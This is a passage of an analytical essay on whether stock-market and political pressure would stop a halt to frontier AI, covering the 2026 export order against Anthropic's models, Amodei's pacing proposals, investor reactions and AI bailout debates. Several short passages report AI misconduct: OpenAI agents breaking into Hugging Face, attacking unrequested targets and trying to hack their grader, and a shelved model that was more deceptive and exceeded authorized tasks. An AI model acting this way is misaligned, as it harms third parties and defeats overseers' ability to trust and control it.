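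On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### An export rule that shut out Americans too

Lutnick relied on export law. Anthropic needed a license to send the models abroad or provide them to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, the requirement covered foreign customers in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

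Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a Weiss Ratings investment newsletter, found no public evidence that the company had since built such a check, and expected that building one would take several quarters. Another order with immediate effect would probably lead to another full shutdown.

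Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tell a company that it needs a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials call this private notice an "is-informed" letter.

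The bureau can issue an is-informed letter quickly because it does not have to publish a rule first. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve these letters.

The order might not have survived in court. Anthropic's customers send requests to computers that run the model and get answers back, without ever receiving a copy of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had concluded that such remote access to software is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau had none. The regulation on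 military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks, so judges had little time to consider the legal objections. A developer that fought the order in court might have won an injunction, and a longer halt would need a firmer legal basis, as Germany's reactor closures did.

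### Costs to customers and to Anthropic

Anthropic objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." That figure is probably the number of people who could have used Fable 5. Few of them could have come to depend on it in three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Businesses that had connected Fable 5 to their software had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every internal tool that used the model and disable it or switch it to another model. Before switching, they had to check whether their contracts and regulators allowed the substitute. Companies whose systems automatically adopted the newest model were especially exposed.

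Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost, but its total revenue gives an upper limit. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the company's revenue in May at an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Anthropic would have lost that much only if every customer had stopped paying for every model, so the real loss was probably a small fraction of it.

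Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers after the shutdown. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so it may have slightly raised the growth figure by lowering that quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz found this growth disappointing and blamed stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable's rules on retaining customer data. Anthropic kept the data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, so by his account a safety measure slowed the company's growth.

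Investors may care more about the possibility of another order than about the revenue lost in June. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return and cause "significant reputational harm," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### How investors responded

The letter arrived on a Friday after the stock market had closed, so investors had the weekend to think about it. On Monday, June 15, the S&P 500 rose 1.7 percent and the Nasdaq composite rose 3.1 percent (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/15/2026*, 2026). An index of chip stocks gained about 5.5 percent to a record, and Nvidia rose more than 3 percent (Randewich, *US stocks end sharply higher, chip index hits fresh record*, 2026).

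Investors were responding to a tentative agreement between the United States and Iran to end their war, which lowered oil prices and the risk of higher interest rates. Chip stocks were also recovering from a 12 percent drop between June 3 and June 10, before the order. These gains could easily have hidden a modest loss from the Anthropic news. But if investors had expected the government to shut down AI models across the industry, chip stocks would probably not have risen three times as much as the S&P 500.

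The S&P 500 also finished that week higher, its 11th gain in 12 weeks, according to WDBO's *US stocks drift after oil prices ease and Big Tech stocks fall* (2026). Lutnick was therefore not under pressure from a market crash while he negotiated with Anthropic.

Anthropic had no listed shares, but traders could bet on its value through a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Malwa reports in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* that the contract fell 3.7 percent after the order. Only $8.6 million of these contracts were outstanding, less than 0.001 percent of the $965 billion valuation investors had given Anthropic in May. A few traders could have caused the drop, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's shareholders thought.

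In June, FutureSearch (2026) lowered its pessimistic estimate of what Anthropic would be worth after going public from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its central estimate rose slightly, to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX had just listed at a high price. The order therefore seemed to make a bad outcome worse but have little effect on the most likely one.

Free Systems suspected that investors expected Trump to back down, and some observers did expect it. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. But FutureSearch's central forecast for Fable 5's return was July 22, three weeks later than the actual date, and its range ran to the end of January 2027. Investors who expected a longer shutdown would have had another reason to stay calm, because the government had stopped only one company's newest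 models and its competitors were still selling theirs.

### Foreign users and allied governments

The order made no exception for allies. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, pointed out that the government favored selling advanced AI chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order as written barred the institute's foreign staff from using the model.

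The loss of the models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios did not name these allies or report any official protest. Lutnick traveled to France with Trump for a Group of Seven summit days after sending the letter, so allied leaders could have complained in person, but it is not public whether any did.

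Foreign partners also had to wait longer, evidently because Lutnick had put American users first. The June 26 exemption covered US organizations and their foreign employees. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners, including those abroad.

Societal dependence on AI, which Barnett lists as an obstacle to restraint, did not prevent this order, partly because many dependent users lived abroad and could not vote in US elections. Linthicum expected some foreign customers to switch to AI from their own countries, although he thought Europe had no real alternative. If repeated US orders led other governments to develop their own models, a later US halt would stop less of the world's AI.

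### Why the government lifted the order

Officials and Anthropic both attributed the end of the dispute to technical work and new promises. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress," that the department had assessed the risk of diversion, and that suitable safeguards were in place. He also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and future releases. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

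Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.
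- It would tell them quickly about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The new safeguard may not have been enough by itself. Anthropic reported that the government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong." If so, the commitments may have mattered at least as much as the technical fix. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fix removed a serious danger or gave officials a way to back down.

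Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to press for the models' return. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed it, including some from Nvidia and Adobe. They argued that the ability officials feared was normal for any model built to write secure software.

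On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence he had, who could restore access and what criteria they would use. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), cited harm to researchers, businesses and American competitiveness, but did not mention share prices. They asked for answers by June 26, the day Lutnick exempted the first organizations, possibly by coincidence. The criteria he used are still not public.

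Amazon's role does not fit the market argument well. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and according to Roytburg, that stake had produced more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Yet according to media reports, Amazon took its researchers' findings to the White House. Amazon may have had something to gain, since it also sells competing models, and its researchers may simply have been alarmed. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter, and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

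There was financial pressure, but the clearest evidence is of pressure on Anthropic. Semafor reported that the coming share sale made the company more eager to settle, since it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while an important product is off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. A developer that needs investors' money may give in to regulators sooner than one that does not, which is the opposite of what the market argument implies.

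### What the order proves about a halt

An administration that had promoted AI and boasted about share prices cut off access to a leading model within hours. This contradicts the strongest version of the market argument, that no government would dare to interfere. It is much weaker evidence about a halt that would cause a crash, because the government stopped only two new models from one company. Older models and competitors' models remained available, and the government did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

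Officials may also have been unusually willing to act against Anthropic. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

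A senior official gave a different explanation, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both explanations may be true, but neither shows that the government would have treated a company it liked the same way.

OpenAI's case provides some evidence on that point. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI was not in a comparable public dispute with the administration at the time. The request was milder than the June order because delaying a release does not take away a service people already use. But the order probably made such requests harder to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

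Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments." The government never did so, which leaves the halt that would cost investors most untested. The June shutdown also cost little, partly because few customers depended on Fable 5 yet.

Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, so a similar order would now also cause them immediate losses, and they could lobby against it. They would have little basis for claiming surprise, though, because Anthropic described the June order in its prospectus.

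## The call to slow AI development and the market's response, September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several competitors agreed within hours. On Monday, investors sold shares in chip makers and bought shares in some of the chip makers' largest customers. Unlike the government order in June, which had stopped two models from one company, Amodei's call was a proposal for the whole industry, and no company had announced a general stop to training.

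### The July letter and Amodei's essay

AI companies' own employees had made a similar appeal in the summer. On July 28, a group of 1,134 employees of developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei signed it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they turned to the government because no lab could risk slowing down alone.

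That month, OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Semafor, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the incident "very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the employees' letter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, arguing that a few institutions should not control the most powerful AI.

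*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Amodei wrote that AI had improved much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

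He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

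Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. The proposal therefore falls short of a halt in any of its three forms, but it was still a change of position for him. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), in January he had considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on. That objection had nothing to do with share prices.

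Competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, so the second step could require government help. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's wish for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies would not need an exemption to obey a government order, which is another reason a halt imposed by law may be easier to arrange than a voluntary one.

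In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, replied, "Dario is right." According to Parekh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Huang sells the chips that Microsoft and Google buy, so these positions match the companies' financial interests fairly well. Zuckerberg is an exception, since Meta is also one of the largest buyers of those chips.

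### Why chip makers fell and their customers rose

The essay appeared while the stock market was closed, so investors could first respond on Monday, September 14. The prices of individual companies below are from late that morning, as reported in Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The closing figures are from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

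| Shares or index | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | Morning | down almost 6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Morning | down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia | Morning | down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Morning | down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Morning | up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Morning | up 1.6% |
| Alphabet | Morning | up almost 2% |
| S&P 500 | Close | down 0.48% |
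| Nasdaq composite | Close | down 0.56% |
| Technology sector of the S&P 500 | Close | down 1.67% |
| Communication services sector of the S&P 500 | Close | up 2.79% |

Alphabet and Meta dominate the communication services sector, so they had probably gained more by the close than they had in the morning.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, hyperscalers have to keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, he told Roytburg, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. Amazon's cash flow had similarly surged after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and kept using the ones it had.

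Suppose a hyperscaler has $100 billion a year after running costs and spends $80 billion of it on new data centers, leaving $20 billion. Cutting construction by half would triple what it has left, to $60 billion, but its suppliers would lose $40 billion in sales. If the six largest hyperscalers halved the $850 billion they were expected to spend on AI in 2026, they would keep $425 billion that would otherwise have gone to their suppliers.

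Luria's argument weakens the claim that a halt would cut the market's value sharply. The estimate of lost household spending counts every AI company's index weight as exposed, as if chip makers and their customers would all lose together. In a mild slowdown, hyperscalers would gain some of what chip makers lost, and a saver with an index fund would own both.

The argument holds only while the hyperscalers can keep selling their existing models. They could do so during a pause in training, but not under an order withdrawing all leading models, which would greatly reduce the use of their data centers. They also could not stop spending immediately, because they have signed long leases and contracts. Part of their share prices also depends on the growth that better models are expected to bring.

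Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued instead that Meta rose because it and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. He added that China was not slowing down, and one of its leading developers, Z.AI, had just raised $5 billion. Meta would presumably have to keep buying chips to catch up, so Ives's account fits the fall in chip stocks less well than Luria's does. Neither account explains Amazon's shares very well. Its large stake in Anthropic might have worried investors, but Alphabet has a large stake too, and its shares rose.

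### How much the essay moved the market

Other bad news reached investors that Monday. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel in the morning because of the conflict in the Middle East, and it settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year Treasuries touched 5 percent. After a report of high inflation the previous Friday, traders put the chance of an interest rate increase that Wednesday at 88 percent.

Higher interest rates and oil prices usually hurt most companies, so they could easily account for the whole fall in the S&P 500. They could also account for part of the fall in chip stocks, which tend to swing more than the market. But they don't obviously explain why investors bought Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta on the same morning. The split between chip makers and their customers is therefore better evidence than the closing index of how investors understood the essay.

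Even the split may reflect a small change in expectations. Luria doubted the slowdown was real because the labs had not announced a moratorium on training. In his view, either everyone races or everyone agrees to slow down, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

The investor's model described earlier predicts that a two-year pause in training would initially cut the S&P 500 by 27.8 percent. If investors accepted that figure, each additional percentage point in the chance of such a pause should lower the index by 0.278 percent. Monday's fall of 0.48 percent would then mean that they thought a pause had become only 1.7 points more likely, even if the essay had caused the entire fall. But the index would have fallen by the same amount if they thought a slowdown had become 10 points more likely and would lower the index by just 4.8 percent. The closing price is consistent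 with both cases, so a calm market that day does not show that a real halt would do little damage to stock prices.

The loss was also too small to put much pressure on officials. Households own $65 trillion of stocks, so a 0.48 percent fall would cost them about $312 billion. If they cut annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $6 billion, or 0.02 percent of GDP.

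The market soon recovered, and investors had gained overall within weeks of the essay. According to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), the Nasdaq stood about 12 percent below its October record after the sell-off of November 5, which puts the record about 5 percent above the September 14 close. However, investors may have stopped worrying about a slowdown because the president had rejected it.

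The expected rate increase also meant that if a halt had caused a crash that month, the Fed would have had to choose between supporting the economy and restraining prices. A government that can choose when to order a halt would do better to avoid a period of high inflation.

### Trump's rejection and the proposals for a law

President Trump had rejected a slowdown before Monday, saying during a visit to Ireland that it would give China an advantage and blaming unnamed "negative forces" for the concern, according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. On Monday he called the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX," as Associated Press' *Trump calls concerns over rogue AI a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026) reported. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or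 potentially bad" things, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

In these accounts, Trump's stated reasons were competition with China and his belief that the danger was invented. He did not mention share prices, and nothing he said supports the claim that fear of a crash decided the matter. He may still have been thinking about the market, since he often points to it as a measure of his success, and a politician who would suffer from a crash has a motive to disbelieve warnings that might lead to one.

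His denial also limits what can be learned from the episode about the market argument. The reader who wrote to Yglesias asked what would happen if the administration had come to see the danger, but a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to order a slowdown, whatever it would cost investors.

The White House nevertheless took some precautions that autumn. During a state visit in September, it announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also published an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, according to his follow-up essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Neither measure requires a developer to delay anything, so neither threatens share prices. The administration accepted these parts of the plan and left out limits on speed, as the market argument would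 predict. Its worry about China would also lead to that choice.

Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that the government regulate leading models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

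His November outline would extend this power to training and use inside the company. According to Parekh, it would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Developers could not deploy models, or continue training them, if their safety measures had not kept up with the models' abilities.

These rules were still only an outline at the end of November. The three bills Amodei endorsed, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, target China's access to advanced chips and would not slow American developers. He also wanted any federal law to leave states free to pass stricter ones, a position Mowshowitz (2026) supported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The speed of the tariff pause is a good argument for putting such limits in a law, because a president cannot suspend a law alone.

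The lack of detail is a political problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observed that nobody knew what pacing would involve, so opponents could accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want. He still expected the government to attempt pacing soon, as the speed of progress began to frighten people. The lack of detail also affects investors, who can estimate the cost of a 60-day wait but not the cost of a policy that might be anything from an inspection to a moratorium.

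### OpenAI's delayed listing and its shelved model

OpenAI was not yet listed. Altman confirmed in September that it had postponed its initial public offering until 2027, while Anthropic still planned to hold its own in the autumn. Xinhua linked the delay to the safety debate, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons, including high interest rates.

The contrast drew criticism of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO." He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on serious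 government penalties.

Karpf is right that evaluators without legal powers cannot stop anything. But in criticizing the share sale, he assumes that delaying it would have made AI safer. Anthropic might have borrowed the money or raised it privately instead, and faced much the same pressure to earn it back.

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

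OpenAI's shares were not traded on an exchange, so any market reaction would have had to come through partners and suppliers such as Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. The Nasdaq's October record suggests that investors did not see the decision as a lasting threat to the industry. They had little reason to, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a developer under heavy financial pressure can hold back a finished model for a short time, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer could give one up permanently.

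### Whether a stock market listing makes a pause harder

A company faces new pressures once it is listed. Its share price shows publicly how investors judge every decision, and employees who hold shares can see what a delay costs them. Shareholders often sue after a sharp fall in the price. A company that wants to sell more shares, or to pay for acquisitions with them, also needs the price to stay high.

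However, investors were putting pressure on developers before any of them listed. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an August blog post by someone who regretted missing the employees' letter, warned that market competition and "a need to pay off their debts to justify their valuations" would make the two leading companies rush, though both were private at the time. The pressure may be greatest just before a share sale, when a company still needs investors' money. Once it has the money, it can survive a longer pause. In June, Anthropic's coming sale seems to have made it quicker to settle with the government, so investors can also push a company toward caution.

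Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to choose a pause. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. If they make an informed decision and have no personal stake in it, a court will rarely overrule them. Directors of an ordinary company could also defend a pause as good for the business in the long run, but Anthropic's directors would not have to show that shareholders will profit.

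Listing does make it much easier to challenge such a decision. In a private public benefit corporation, shareholders need a combined stake of at least 2 percent to sue over how directors strike the balance. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that meant about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Thousands of investors could therefore sue Anthropic's board for pausing or for not pausing, though they would probably lose either way.

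Control of the board matters more than lawsuits. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and planned for it to choose a majority of the directors. As long as the trust has that power, shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares but cannot easily vote in directors who would end it. The trustees would also have to accept a long fall in the company's value, and no public event has tested whether they would.

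Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company had told them before the sale that AI might soon speed up its own development. In an amended filing of November 10, Anthropic reported reaching its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic priced its shares, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November until at least January. For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

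Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to Parekh. If investors punished any delay, one would expect the shares to have fallen. But this was only one morning of trading in a new and volatile stock. Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or they may have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

The steps were also small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the 14-day wait was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei still considered a pause "both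 infeasible and undesirable," but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei's own explanation for moving slowly was about competitors. He considered six weeks a long time because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was willing to accept a waiting period four to six times as long as Anthropic's if the law imposed it on everyone. This difference suggests competition limits what Anthropic will do alone more than its new shareholders do, although they would certainly object if it lost its lead. A law covering every leading developer would remove much of that objection, but it would also bring back the larger market losses that come with stopping the whole industry.

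## The dispute over rescuing AI companies, 2025–2026

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government could guarantee some of the loans behind AI data centers. Critics took this as a first request for a bailout, and she withdrew the idea within days. Politicians have argued ever since about whether to rescue AI companies that run out of money, and some now want the public to own part of them. The dispute shows how much officials are willing to let AI investors lose, and halting a dangerous system would cause similar losses.

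### The "backstop" remark

OpenAI had recently signed more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals (Slashdot, *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*). At a Wall Street Journal event, its CFO, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI was seeking support from "banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" sources. Asked to explain, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*). She said federal guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" because nobody knew how long an AI data center would stay useful (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025).

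Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and lenders who worry about the resale value of its chips offer $6 billion at 9 percent interest. With a federal guarantee, they might offer $9 billion at 5 percent. The company would then put in $1 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion, and its annual interest would fall from $540 million to $450 million despite the larger loan. But if the data center lost its tenants and sold for $3 billion, taxpayers would owe the lenders $6 billion. A government that had guaranteed many such loans would have to pay out on them if it ordered a broad halt.

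Friar soon wrote that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that government and the private sector both had to help build industrial capacity. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would neither need nor seek one, Quartz reported.

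Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter to the White House on November 18, 2025, she suggested that OpenAI might be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the economy, so that a rescue became unavoidable (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). Her office later said that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October had asked that a semiconductor tax credit cover more of the AI supply chain (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

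Healthy companies often ask for tax credits, so these requests don't prove that OpenAI plans to become too big to fail. But Warren's concern doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because public loans and guarantees would make the company's failure more expensive for the government.

### The case against a bailout

Later that November, Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk recession. In a report for the Open Markets Institute from around March 2026, Matthew Scherer treats that warning and Friar's remark as early signs of a bailout campaign. Scherer uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, in which the government gives a company money or guarantees, and covert ones, in which it helps by relaxing regulations, cutting taxes or shielding the company from competition.

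Companies that want a bailout usually argue that they are important and that they deserve help, either because they are fundamentally sound or because something unforeseeable hit them. Scherer thinks neither argument would work for AI companies. They employ too few people for a rescue to save many jobs directly. Nvidia and Alphabet together had about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008. Technology companies also don't hold people's deposits, so a court can spend months reorganizing one without freezing anyone's money. Scherer worries most about a recession caused by something other than AI, such as a war, because AI companies could then present themselves as innocent victims.

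He recommends several policies for a crash:

- Failing AI companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy, which either restructures their debts or sells their assets to repay creditors.
- Regulators should stop the technology giants from buying up OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply.
- Public money should go to people, such as retirees, insurance policyholders and customers of electric utilities that borrowed to serve data centers.
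- Congress should restrict circular financing, close the loopholes that let companies hide debt, and make large private companies disclose as much as listed ones.

The second policy could undermine the first. Acharya and Yorulmazer's work on banks suggests that a government can refuse a rescue more easily when healthy competitors can buy the failing company. The technology giants would be the obvious buyers in an AI crash, and excluding them would leave creditors with less and increase the pressure for a bailout. Scherer's worry about monopoly is reasonable, but the government might have to decide whether monopoly or a bailout is worse.

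Supporters of the industry usually appeal to security or growth. Friar's clarification mentioned American strength in technology, and Senator Ted Cruz defended a proposed ban on state AI laws by saying "America has to beat China in the AI race." Neither was asking for a bailout, but Scherer expects companies to reuse the argument in a crash. He replies that generative AI makes too many errors to be strategically important. That reply looks weak after June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because it feared foreign military intelligence services could use them.

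Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, give a better answer in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), an August article in The American Prospect. They point out that bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders, but the data centers and intellectual property still exist. If the country needs the technology for its security, another company can buy it and run it. This is a good argument against rescuing shareholders, but it also means that letting a developer fail would not make a dangerous model safe, because creditors would want to sell the model to someone who could earn money from it.

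Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis's argument is mainly political. They cite a Pew poll in which 47 percent of respondents wrongly believed that the 2008 bank bailout began under President Obama, who took office after Congress had passed it. They conclude that voters will blame whichever party is in power when anger over a rescue builds. This gives Democrats a selfish reason to oppose a rescue, which may be more dependable than a principled one.

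On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a House resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that the resolution also calls for protecting workers and retirement savings and for disclosing more about AI debt. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026), a column on a conservative site, urged Republicans to oppose bailouts too.

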